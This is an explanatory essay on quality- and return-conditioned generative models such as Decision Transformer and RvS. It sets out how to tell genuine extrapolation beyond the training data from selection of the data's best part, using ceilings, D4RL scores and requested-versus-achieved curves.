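# How to tell whether quality-conditioned models exceed their training data or reproduce its best part

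## What quality conditioning is and why its results are ambiguous

Quality conditioning is a way of training generative models, which produce outputs such as text, game moves, molecules or robot actions. Developers label every training example with its quality and train the model to produce the example when given the label. To use the trained model, they enter a label for the quality they want, and the model generates an output. The quality they ask for is the requested level, and the quality that a scorer or a game measures in the output is the achieved level. The procedure does not guarantee that the two match.

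The natural comparison is plain imitation, which trains a model to reproduce good and bad examples in the proportions found in the data, so a model trained on mediocre work produces mediocre work. Labeling each example with a quality score removes much of the harm, because a mediocre example correctly demonstrates how to score a 4. The model can learn about the task from that example without copying it when asked for a 9.

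If a quality-conditioned model produces good work, it may have learned how examples change as quality rises and continued that change past the best of its training data, which is extrapolation. Or its outputs may have the same distribution as the best fraction of that data, which is upper-tail selection. Both explanations predict an improvement over imitation, so published gains are hard to interpret.

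### A text model and a game player

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with short codes placed before each passage. For product reviews, one code was the star rating. A language model learns to predict each next word from the words before it, so training on enthusiastic reviews that begin with "Rating: 5.0" teaches it which words tend to follow that rating. When a user typed a five-star rating, the model continued with praise for a hair product, and when the rating was one star, it continued with a complaint about a flimsy case. Quality conditioning uses the same method, but the grade is for the writing rather than the product.

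Games supply a more exact label. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from rewards, success is usually measured by the return, which is the total reward collected over one episode, such as a full game. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned recorded Atari games into sequences of triples, each containing the points still to come in that game, the current screen and the button the player pressed. The model learned to predict the button. To have it play, the experimenter enters a target score. The model then picks a button, the program subtracts any points the game awards from the target, and these two steps repeat.

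On the game Breakout, this model averaged 267.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. The same network without the score input averaged 138.9. The spread over three training runs was wide (about 98 and 62 points, respectively). The recordings came from a learning program at many stages of its training, including early ones when it played badly. Even if the difference between the averages is real, the model could have nearly doubled the other network's average just by not imitating the bad games, and we can't tell from the averages how high the best recorded game scored.

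### From commands to tags

The idea appeared in two papers in December 2019. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards, but Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed using them as input commands that tell the agent to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time. Every stretch of recorded behaviour fulfils some command of this form, so a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples. Schmidhuber already hoped for extrapolation. He wrote that the agent could go on to "get even more reward within even less time", and suggested, among other settings, requesting twice the largest cumulative reward ever achieved. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, provided the first implementation.

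Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at nearly the same method and described the result as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that generalises to larger returns. Their derivation supports a more modest claim, because it trains the policy only on returns that have actually occurred. Their algorithm improves performance through a loop. It draws a target from near the top of the returns collected so far, plays an episode, labels that episode with the return it actually obtained, adds it to the data and retrains. The loop can make progress even when the policy misses its target, because any lucky episode raises the top of the data for the next round. A rising learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a model at any one moment exceeded the data it was trained on.

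Decision Transformer removed the loop by learning offline from a fixed set of recordings, and "better than the data" has a stable meaning only when the data is fixed. Chen and colleagues illustrated the idea with shortest paths on a small graph, where each step short of the goal loses one point. They trained the model only on random walks, requested the highest possible return, and obtained optimal paths. But a random walk on a small graph will sometimes take the shortest route by chance, so the model may only have reproduced a path from its data. It also chose the highest plausible return again at every node, so it could have joined the good beginning of one walk to the good end of another.

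With text, the labels mostly became tags. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) sorted a language model's own samples by reward into five equal groups and gave each group a token. They then generated new samples using the top group's token, added them to the pool, and repeated the process. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind programming system that was trained on human contest submissions, each with a line stating whether it was correct, and was always sampled with the line for "correct". In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a score threshold to tag every sentence or line of code in a training corpus as good or bad. Sampling with the good tag cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

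Unlike returns, tags have a maximum, so nobody can request more than "correct" or a group above the top one. A thirteenfold fall in average toxicity is a large practical gain, but selecting the cleaner sentences would also bring this kind of gain.

The method is now used in robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, conditioned a large robot-control model on a yes-or-no label for advantage, which measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average from the same situation. Together with new practice data and human corrections, this more than doubled the robots' throughput on some of the hardest tasks. *ALIGN* (October 2026) lists several such systems and proposes to predict the label directly instead of computing a continuous advantage and applying a threshold.

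### What a perfect learner would do

Elementary probability answers much of the question. Let s be the state, which is everything visible when the action is chosen, such as the screen, or the prompt and the words written so far. Let a be the action, such as a button or a next word, and let g be the return. The behaviour policy b(a|s) is the probability that whoever produced the data chose a in state s. The probability that an episode from that source has return g after action a in state s is p(g|s,a), and p(g|s) is that probability averaged over the actions the source would take.

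Given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit anything, training converges on p(a|s,g): how often the source chose a in state s, counting only the episodes that earned g. The probability that the source chooses a and then earns g factors in two ways,

b(a|s) p(g|s,a) = p(g|s) p(a|s,g),

and dividing by p(g|s) gives Bayes' rule for the conditioned policy:

p(a|s,g) = b(a|s) p(g|s,a) / p(g|s).

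*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) starts from this formula and treats it as a reweighting of the behaviour in the data.

Suppose that in a certain position the recorded players made a safe move 90% of the time and a bold move 10% of the time. They went on to score ten points after 1% of the safe moves and 30% of the bold ones. If the user requests ten points, the reweighting gives the bold move a weight of 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 and the safe move 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the model makes the bold move 77% of the time. A move that no player ever made there has b(a|s) = 0, so its probability stays at zero whatever score the user requests.

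Inside the range of the data, then, selection is not merely one hypothesis about a quality-conditioned model. It is what the model does if it has learned its task perfectly. Conditioned on a grade, a perfect text model writes what the source writes when the source earns that grade. In a game without chance the perfect player achieves exactly the return requested, and that return already occurs in the data. (Where chance plays a part it can do worse, because the formula credits lucky actions along with good ones.)

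Amin and colleagues use a version of the formula with an exponent, which shifts the policy further towards the favoured actions. Actions that start with zero probability still have zero probability afterwards. The paper's theoretical guarantee is that the new policy's average reward is at least as high as the old one's, and an average is much easier to beat than a maximum.

All this applies to the unit that carries the label, which may not be the unit that people later judge. Korbak and colleagues, for example, label sentences rather than documents. Suppose half of all sentences are good, independently of one another. Then only about one in a million twenty-sentence documents contains nothing but good sentences. A model that draws every sentence from the good half writes such a document every time. Its documents may well be better than any in its training set, even though none of its sentences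 is better than the good ones it learned from.

The formula is undefined for grades above the range in the data. If no episode from the source earns g, then p(g|s) is zero, p(g|s,a) is zero for every action the source takes, and the right-hand side is 0/0. The training objective doesn't constrain the model there either, because it sums prediction errors over recorded pairs of label and action, and a label that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. Two networks can fit grades 1 to 10 equally well and behave differently at 12. One may treat 12 as if it were 10, while the other may continue the change it learned between 6 and 10, or produce useless output. The outcome depends on how the network generalises, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

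Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that a sufficiently simple and structured model can use low-return episodes to inform its behaviour at high returns. But their guarantee assumes that the requested return has nonzero probability in the data, so it does not cover extrapolation to returns absent from the data.

The best recorded score may also be lower than the best score the source can achieve. A source that scores 12 once in a million games will almost certainly leave no 12 in a record of ten thousand. A model that scores 12 has then beaten every recorded game, but it may have done nothing its source could not do.

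### The imitation ceiling

Much of the interest in this subject comes from an argument that a language model trained only to predict human text has a cap near human level. The best possible predictor gives every continuation the probability with which people would write it, so sampling from it produces the sort of text people write, at about the same level. More data and a larger network bring the model closer to this predictor but not past it. Amin and colleagues likewise hold that a robot policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations.

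The argument is about the model's outputs, and the model's abilities may not have the same cap. Someone who writes a crossword clue starts from the answer, but a model that predicts the page must get from the clue to the answer, which is harder. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that learn from rewards by trial and error as well as from prediction. Still, it has force for prediction alone, and the obvious way around it is to ask for something better than people usually write.

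In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the argument to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who rejected it. Sutskever said that you could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, but the network would have a fair chance of extrapolating how they would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, because predicting their words well requires understanding the thoughts and feelings that produced them. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

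This is quality conditioning in everyday language. The description of the person is the label, and that label lies above the range in the training data. In the formula, the source b is human writers and g is a level that none of them reaches, which is the 0/0 case. So the proposal is a conjecture about how networks generalise, and it needs to be tested by measurement because a plausible story about understanding cannot establish it.

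The measurement also has to distinguish two outcomes that look alike to a reader. If a request for high quality only selects from what the model learned, the model writes like the ablest people in its data. That would be useful, but its output would stay capped at the top of the human range, and raising the cap would require better examples. If the model extrapolates, requesting higher quality can itself improve the output beyond that range. Impressive outputs don't show which has happened, because hardly any reader knows the best of several billion documents. Chen and colleagues asked whether Decision Transformer was only cloning a subset of its data, and found that on most tasks it performed about as well as percentile behaviour cloning, which imitates only the best episodes.

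Suppose a model is trained on essays graded from 1 to 10, with an average grade of 5. When asked for a 12, it writes essays that average 8.5. That is 3.5 grades higher than imitating the training set as a whole would give, but a model that had only learned to write like the best tenth of the essays could produce the same average.

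## State the claim: which ceiling, and exceeded by what

The essay model's training essays were scored on a scale that ran up to 10, and the user who requested a 12 got essays that averaged 8.5. The researchers could truthfully report that they had requested a level above anything in the training data, that the essays were better than the training data on average, and that conditioning on quality had improved the model's writing. From those claims, a reader in a hurry would probably conclude, wrongly, that requesting a 12 took the model past the best essays it had trained on.

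The three statements need different evidence. The first concerns only the return someone requested, and a high return is easy to request. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, trained controllers for simulated robots to keep working when some of their observations go missing. For eight of their nine datasets, they requested a higher return than any recorded episode had earned. In one set of recordings of halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, the best episode earned 5,309 points, and they requested 12,000. They did not claim to have exceeded the data. The requested return was a setting, so it is not evidence of what the robot achieved.

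The second statement is about the level the output achieves, and whether it is true depends on which level in the data the output has to beat. The third is about cause, so testing it requires comparing outputs that differ in the request and in as little else as possible.

The second can hold without the first. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network on recordings of 41 Atari games and generated the requests automatically. At every step, the network estimates the probability of each possible return R, on a scale from −20 to 100. The program multiplies each probability by exp(10(R + 20)/120) and samples a request from the result. Each extra point of return raises the odds of a request by about 9%, but a return with an estimated probability near zero usually stays very unlikely. The requests are high but plausible given the recordings, and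 Lee and colleagues still report that the model outperforms its data.

The conditioned network beat a twin trained without return labels in 31 of the 41 games. This is decent evidence that labels and requests together improve on plain imitation. It doesn't show what would happen if the program requested a return above those in the data, because the program is built to avoid such requests.

Some systems exceed their training data without being given a target quality. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) describes a program that learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Trained on recordings of mediocre play in 40 games, it could "substantially extrapolate beyond dataset performance". Here "extrapolate" means achieving a higher score than the recorded games did as a group, which is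 a weaker claim than the word suggests.

### Six candidate ceilings

An invented dataset illustrates the choices. It holds 10,000 texts whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Nobody sees a text's true quality, only a recorded score equal to that quality plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The figures that follow use true quality because the ceilings are easier to understand without the error, which will matter later for checking the scores.

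The average quality of the best fraction q of the texts is

50 + 10 × φ(z)/q,

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction q of the area above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, which gives 67.6. For the top 1%, the same formula gives 76.7. The best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best text has a quality of about 88.5.

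Two further ceilings are the best writer's average and the best existing answer to each prompt. Suppose that 100 writers contributed 100 texts each. The writers' averages have a standard deviation of 6, and each writer's texts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8, which makes the overall standard deviation 10. The best writer then averages about 65. Suppose also that the texts answer 1,000 equally difficult prompts, with ten texts per prompt and writers matched to prompts at random. The best of the ten answers to a prompt then has an expected quality of about 65.4.

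| Ceiling | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset average | Is the model better than imitation of everything? | 50 |
| Best source's average | Is it better than the ablest contributor usually is? | about 65 |
| Best example for the same prompt | Does it improve on the best answer already given to this prompt? | about 65.4 |
| Average of the top q percent | Is it better than a typical member of the best group? | 67.6 for 10%, 76.7 for 1% |
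| Best single example | Is it better than everything in the data? | about 88.5 |
| Outside reference, such as an expert's score | Is it good enough for some purpose? | set independently of the data |

A model whose texts average 70 has exceeded the dataset average, the best writer, the best answer to a typical prompt and the average of the top 10%. It is still well below the top 1% and even further below the best text. Whether it "surpasses its training data" therefore depends on which of these six ceilings is meant.

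A model's achieved average rules out upper-tail selection by itself only when it exceeds the quality of the best single text. Solving the formula for the fraction shows that an average of 70 is the average of the best 5.8% of the texts, and an average of 80 is that of the best 0.35%, which is 35 texts. Any average between 50 and the quality of the best text corresponds to some top fraction of the data, and a model that had learned to write like that fraction would reach it without extrapolating. Within that range, it takes a different kind of experiment to tell whether the model extrapolated.

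The best single example is the least stable of the ceilings because it rests on one text, and its expected quality rises with the number of texts. If the same writers had produced 1,000 texts, the expected best would be 82.4, and with a million it would be 98.6. The average of the top 10% would stay at 67.6. Anyone who uses the best single example as the ceiling should therefore report the size of the dataset.

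*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets the ceiling at the best source's average. The data come from k experts, each answer has a reward, and a model transcends the experts when its average reward is higher than any expert's. This is a sensible bar for imitation because a model that reproduces an equal mixture of the experts gets the mean of their averages, which can't exceed the highest of them. In the paper's chess experiments, models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at about 1,500.

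A rating, however, summarises a player's usual strength and is not an upper limit on their best game. In the invented dataset, just selecting the top 10% of texts gives an average of 67.6, above the best writer's 65, because every writer sometimes writes better than usual. Selection alone can therefore beat the best source, and a claim to have beaten the best *player* in the data should not be treated as a claim to have beaten the best *game*.

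Setting a separate ceiling for each prompt matters most when prompts differ in difficulty. If some prompts are easy, the highest-quality texts in the dataset will mostly be answers to those, so a model could write the best answer yet to a hard prompt and still fall far short of the best text overall. Conversely, a model tested only on easy prompts can exceed the average of the dataset's top 10% with ordinary answers.

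### 126% of human level

The distinction applies to the headline result of Lee and colleagues. They use the same kind of scale as the Breakout scores, with human level at 100%, and combine the games with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. On this measure, the model scored 126% and its training data scored 101%.

The 126% therefore exceeds two ceilings, an outside reference and the data's typical level. Exceeding the first is weak evidence of learning beyond the data, since the recordings were already at human level by the same measure. The second comparison has the same weakness as the Breakout one. The recordings come from 50 points along each of two training runs per game, including weak ones, so a model could score above 101% just by playing like the later recordings.

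The 25-point difference is probably real. Lee and colleagues trained their largest network, with 200 million parameters, only once, but they trained a 40-million-parameter network five times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 5 points. The smaller network averaged 95%, below the typical level of its data, although it had the same data and the same method of choosing requests as the larger one. Choosing high requests was therefore not enough on its own to lift a network above 101%. A claim about the best of the data has to rest on the paper's separate comparison of the model's three best attempts at each game with the best recorded score.

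### What 100 means in D4RL

Much of the evidence on quality conditioning comes from D4RL, a collection of fixed recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, gave it a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

Random actions thus score 0 and an expert scores 100, but the definition of "expert" differs between groups of tasks. For the simulated running and hopping robots, it is a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with as much practice as it needed. For a robot hand, it is a policy that first imitated human demonstrations and then improved through practice. In simple mazes and traffic control, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. For several other tasks, a score of 100 is instead an estimate of the highest possible score. Fu and colleagues did not use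 the best episode in the dataset to set 100 for any of these tasks.

The reference scores also stay the same for every dataset of a given robot, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For halfcheetah they are −280.18 for random actions and 12,135 for the expert. The "medium" recordings of halfcheetah come from a partly trained policy whose best episode earned 5,309 points. On the D4RL scale that is 100 × (5,309 + 280)/(12,135 + 280), or 45. The ceiling for these data is therefore 45, not the expert's score of 100.

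*Skill Decision Transformer* (Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) lists the average and best normalised score in several datasets, along with the published scores of various methods. The table shows two of those methods, Decision Transformer, which is quality-conditioned, and IQL (implicit Q-learning), which learns to estimate the value of actions and is not conditioned on a requested quality. "Medium-replay" data are recordings of the medium policy's training.

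| Dataset | Data average | Data best | Decision Transformer | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 41 | 45 | 43 | 47 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 27 | 42 | 37 | 44 |
| ant, medium | 80 | 107 | 94 | 101 |
| hopper, medium | 44 | 100 | 68 | 66 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 17 | 99 | 63 | 95 |
| walker2d, medium | 62 | 92 | 74 | 78 |

IQL's score of 101 on the ant robot is the only one in its column above expert level, but the recordings include an episode that scored 107. Its 47 on halfcheetah is two points higher than the best of 1,000 recorded episodes, even though it looks like a failure.

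Decision Transformer's column is more relevant here. In all six rows, the model scores above the data average but not above the best recorded episode. Whether quality conditioning "exceeds its data" on these tasks therefore depends on which of the two ceilings is meant.

Newer methods show the same thing with larger gaps. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 79.3 on the medium halfcheetah data, which is well short of the expert but about 4,250 points above the best recorded episode. The method trains several models of how the robot moves and lets the policy practise inside them. Because it has no requested level, this very convincing case of exceeding the data is not evidence about requests.

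Even in the datasets labelled "expert", the highest score isn't 100. The best returns reported by Hu and colleagues, converted with the reference scores in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), are 92.9 for halfcheetah, 109.1 for walker2d and 116.1 for hopper. Lin and colleagues list one method that averages 95.9 on the halfcheetah expert data and another that averages 112.4 on the hopper expert data. If the papers used the same release of the recordings, the halfcheetah average exceeds the best recorded episode, while the hopper average falls short of it.

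In some tasks, no model can exceed the best example in the data because that example already has the maximum score. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves through a maze and earns a single point for reaching the goal. Any successful episode therefore scores 100, the maximum. The average in one of these datasets is 1.2, so a model that always reaches the goal improves on the average more than eightyfold but only equals the best episode. Such tasks can still test whether a model combines parts of different routes, but showing a return above the best in the data requires a task where the best example scores below the maximum.

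Outside reinforcement learning, scores on *Design-Bench* (2022) can mislead in a similar way. The benchmark tests methods for designing things such as DNA sequences and superconducting materials from a fixed set of measured examples. A score of 1 marks the best design in a larger dataset that the model never sees in full, so a design can score below 1 and still be better than everything in the training data. Reporting the training data's best score with the results avoids this confusion. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) does so for five Design-Bench tasks, and its method exceeds that score on all five.

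### An average, a best attempt or a chosen model

The model's score needs to be specified as carefully as the ceiling. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* compares the best design its method proposed with the best training example, while Lin and colleagues' halfcheetah result is an average over episodes. An average above the best recorded example is much stronger evidence than a single output above it, because a model that makes many attempts will produce some lucky ones.

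In the invented texts, the top 10% average 67.6. A plain imitator, with an average of 50, writes a text better than that about once in 25 attempts. If its developers show only that text and compare it with the top 10% average, a model that has learned nothing about quality appears to have beaten the best tenth of its data. A fair comparison sets averages against averages, or best attempts against best attempts, and states the number of attempts for both sides.

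Selection can also enter one step earlier, when researchers choose which trained model to report. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many offline reinforcement learning papers report scores for policies that were tuned by testing many settings in the real task. The amount of tuning varies between papers and often goes unreported, so the scores are often not directly comparable. Tuning also complicates a claim about exceeding the data, because each trial in the task supplies information that the recordings don't contain. If a researcher tries 20 requested levels and reports the best, the result depends on both the model and the search, so a fair baseline should get the same number of trials.

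### Other ways to get the same gain

Even when the request, the ceiling and the measurement are specified, a model may exceed the ceiling for reasons other than extrapolation. Upper-tail selection can explain any average score up to that of the best example in the data. Error averaging can raise scores further, because mistakes made by different sources cancel when the model picks the most likely output. Recombination, such as joining the halves of two recorded walks, can also produce outputs better than the best example. Scoring error can make a model appear to exceed the ceiling by rating an output too high or a training example too low.

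*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which an imitating model can outperform its sources: their uncorrelated errors cancel, the model draws on whichever specialist knows the subject, or it combines what different specialists know. None of these requires a quality label, so a quality-conditioned model could beat every example in its training data and do exactly as well without a request for high quality.

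## Vary the requested level and read the curve

An experimenter can test whether requesting high quality matters by changing only the request to a single trained model. The experimenter asks for a low level, then for higher ones, up to and well past the best in the training data, and measures the output each time. These measurements give a curve of achieved level against requested level, and the part past the best level in the training data is evidence about whether the model extrapolates.

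### Drawing the curve

For the essay model, whose training grades run from 1 to 10, a reasonable set of requested grades would be 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20. They are closest together around 10, where the training grades stop, and extend to 20 because some failures appear only far above the training range. At every level, the model answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings and writes enough essays for the error bar on the average to be useful. Training several copies of the network from different random starts also helps, because two copies that produce similar results at 8 may differ at 12.

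Both axes must use the same units. The plot needs a diagonal where achieved quality equals requested quality, and a vertical and a horizontal line at the dataset ceiling. An output is better than the ceiling only if its point lies above the horizontal line, because being to the right of the vertical line means only that the requested level was above the ceiling. Another horizontal line, for the same network trained without labels, requires one extra training run and can help show how much the labels contribute.

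The left-hand part of the plot, where the requested levels lie within the range of the training data, is a check on the method and provides little evidence about extrapolation. If output quality closely matches the requested level there, the labels work. If the curve is flat, the model has learned no trend that it could continue beyond that range.

### Tracking, plateau and collapse

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) sketches three possible shapes for the curve above the maximum, where it can keep following the diagonal, level off, or fall.

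Suppose the essay model averages 10.8 when asked for 11 and 11.6 when asked for 12. This is tracking, and it supports extrapolation better than the other curve shapes do, because the output is better than the best training essay and still improves as the request rises. Both facts are needed. A model that averaged 10.5 at every request from 6 to 20 would also have beaten its data, but its score would not depend on the request, so error averaging or recombination would be a better explanation.

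Upper-tail selection predicts a plateau, such as a score of 8.5 for every request from 10 upwards. A plateau can also appear if the network ignores unfamiliar labels, the input layer maps large numbers to nearly the same value, or the scorer can't give more than 10. So a plateau doesn't support extrapolation, but it doesn't establish that the model is selecting from the top of its data either.

If the average score drops to 5 when the user asks for 12, that network does not extrapolate usefully at that request. The drop isn't evidence for selection either, because a model that kept imitating the best essays would have stayed near 8.5.

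The curve can keep rising when the request goes above the maximum, yet stay below the horizontal line. For example, the essays might average 8.5 at a request of 10 and 9.2 at a request of 12. A model that habitually undershoots will do this, because a larger request compensates for the undershoot. This improvement doesn't show that the model exceeds its training data, because some top fraction of that data has the same average.

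### The Seaquest claim

Chen and colleagues drew such curves for Decision Transformer on Atari games and simulated robots. They found requested and achieved returns highly correlated on every task, with an almost perfect match on Pong, halfcheetah and walker2d. Most of this agreement is in the left-hand part of the plot, where it is expected. Their evidence for extrapolation is a single sentence about the Atari game Seaquest. They write that "we can prompt the Decision Transformer with higher returns than the maximum" in the dataset, and conclude that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

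As worded, the claim is about the return requested, so we need the reported scores to tell whether the achieved return also exceeded the dataset's maximum. For their main Seaquest result, Chen and colleagues requested a return of 1,450, which they describe as about five times the dataset's maximum, so the best recorded game scored about 290. The model averaged 1,129 points, which, taken at face value, is nearly four times the score of the best game in its training data.

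The same network trained without any return label averaged 969. If the comparison with 290 is sound, a network that only imitated mediocre recordings averaged more than three times the best recorded score, which is very hard to believe. The same oddity appears in Qbert, where the requested return of 2,500 was again about five times the maximum. That puts the best recorded game near 500, yet the unlabelled network averaged 2,464.

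The two sets of numbers are most likely in different units. The kind of learning program that made these recordings usually trains on clipped rewards, which count every gain as one point no matter how many points the game awards. An enemy in Seaquest is worth at least 20 points in the game's own scoring. If 290 is a count of clipped rewards, the best recorded game scored several thousand ordinary points, and the model's 1,129 is far below it. The paper doesn't give units for the requested scores, so this is an inference, but it would explain the odd results in both games.

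The claim fails on either reading. If the units differ, only the requested level exceeded the maximum. If they are the same, the model exceeded it, but so did a network that received no request. The labelled network outscored that network by 161 points, but the standard deviation of its own scores over three training runs was 189.

Two facts would weaken even a clean result. First, the recordings were a 1% sample of a learning program's experience (500,000 of 50 million steps), and the best game in a small sample is usually easier to beat than the best game overall. In the invented dataset, a model trained on 10,000 of a million texts could beat the best text in its sample by ten points and still write nothing better than the best of the million. Second, the model's score was only about 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional gamer's score. Improvement is easy at that level, so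 it would be weak evidence about what happens near the top of a human range.

Chen and colleagues requested a return of 6,000 for the halfcheetah robot, and the model trained on the medium recordings achieved about 5,000. If they used the same release of the data as Hu and colleagues, the request was 13% above the best recorded episode and the achieved return was about 6% below it.

### When asking for more makes the output worse

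Nguyen and colleagues tested requests for higher returns than the data contained, comparing Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the current state and the average reward per remaining step needed to meet the request. On the walker2d medium and medium-expert recordings (the latter adds an expert's episodes to the medium ones), RvS still performed well on these requests. On the medium-replay recordings, where most episodes are poor, its achieved return rose with the requested return until near the dataset maximum, then dropped quickly. Decision Transformer's achieved return levelled off on all three datasets.

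Nguyen and colleagues attribute the plateau to Decision Transformer ignoring unfamiliar requests. The model takes in the requested return and the state as separate items in a sequence, and its attention layers, which set how much weight each item gets, can give an unfamiliar request almost none. To test this explanation, they built a version that fuses the request and the state into one item, so that the network can't ignore the request while using the state. Over ten training runs, this version followed the request closely within the range of the data and deteriorated quickly above it. The plateau therefore seems to have come from ignoring the request, and neither version kept improving as the request rose above the range of the data.

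For their main comparison, they requested the expert's return (100 on the D4RL scale) from every model on every dataset. The table shows their results beside the best recorded scores that Sudhakaran and Risi list. The last column gives results for a repaired version of RvS.

| Dataset | Best recorded | RvS | Decision Transformer | RvS, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 45 | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
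| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 42 | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| hopper, medium | 100 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 62.9 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 99 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 87.7 |
| walker2d, medium | 92 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 73.6 |

Both severe collapses are on halfcheetah, where the expert's return is more than twice the best in the data. On the medium-replay recordings, RvS did slightly worse than random actions. For the other three datasets, the request was at or just above the maximum, and RvS did not collapse. Halfcheetah may differ from the other robots in ways that also matter, but the pattern is what one would expect if performance worsens as requests move further outside the data's range. It is also a reason to extend the curve well past the maximum, because a model that looks stable at 1.1 times the maximum can be useless at 2.3 times.

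The repair has two parts. First, the training program samples high-return episodes more often than their share of the data, while still using the poor ones. Second, it takes episodes from the top 5%, raises their labels by a random amount to at least the dataset maximum, and penalises the network for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones. The first part alone improved play at high requests but did not prevent the collapse. With both parts, RvS's average score over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5.

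In the essay example, the relabelling amounts to training the model to answer a request for 12 by writing what the best essayists wrote. This teaches upper-tail selection directly, so performance plateaus instead of collapsing. The last column of the table fits this description, since every score in it is below that of the best recorded episode, though only slightly on halfcheetah.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the repair still allows extrapolation, because the network is also trained on the ordinary objective. As evidence, they report returns on Qbert and Seaquest much higher than the best in the dataset. They used the same requests as Chen and colleagues, so the same doubt about units applies. Their own comparison also undercuts the claim. On Seaquest, the repaired model reached 1.4% of the professional's level and the unlabelled imitator reached 2.1%. On Qbert, they reached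 19.1% and 17.3%, with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points for the imitator. If the repaired model beat the best recorded game, plain imitation did too. They conclude that their method did not achieve the tracking shape, and they leave open whether any method can.

### What the theory promises

The curve has a theoretical counterpart. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far the achieved return can fall below the requested one when the learner has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. Suppose an episode lasts H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1. Three conditions apply. From every starting state, the source of the data must earn exactly the requested return with probability at least α, which is the coverage. Every action must have its usual outcome except with probability at most ε. And the request must go down by each reward as it arrives, as it does in Decision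 Transformer. Then

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the model achieves at least the return the user requested, as long as that return has positive coverage. If the requested return is also the highest possible, the model plays optimally.

Even slight randomness raises the coverage the theorem needs to give a useful guarantee. In a ten-step task where one action in a thousand has an unexpected result, if the source earns the requested return in 10% of episodes, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100, or 1.2 points out of a possible 10. At 1% coverage the limit is 10.2 points, which exceeds the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. A return that appears once in ten thousand episodes has an estimated coverage of only 0.01%, so in such a task the guarantee becomes useless before the requested return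 reaches the dataset maximum.

The theorem guarantees nothing when coverage is zero, because 1/α and the formula for the ideal policy are both undefined. The companion result for finite data also divides by coverage. This does not prove that a network must fail above the range.

In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always returns 0.99, while a gamble returns 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 0.99 chooses the safe action and gets 0.99. A model asked for 1 always gambles, because only the gamble ever returned 1, and it averages 0.01. Both requested returns are in the data, so the curve collapses at the maximum recorded return, without any extrapolation. Where chance affects returns, a fall near the maximum may reflect luck in the best recorded episodes.

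In the other example, the only randomness is in the recorded player's choices. The good route earns one point per step, but the player stays on it only one time in ten at each step. The poor route earns half a point per step, and the player stays on it half the time. To earn k points, the player must stay on the good route for k steps or on the poor one for 2k, with probabilities proportional to 0.1 and 0.25 to the power of k. Each extra point in the request therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the poor route by 2.5. This reverses only when the request passes H/2, the most the poor route can earn in a task of H steps. In a 20-step task, the recorded player scores that high at most once in ten billion episodes. A network that had perfectly learned how behaviour changes as returns rise, and continued that trend, would become more likely to choose the poor route as the request increased.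 Extrapolation therefore requires a trend that leads towards better behaviour, as well as a network that can follow it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the quality of the best recorded episodes fundamentally limits the method. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than their theorem, which covers what they can guarantee, but it is consistent with the curves measured on robots.

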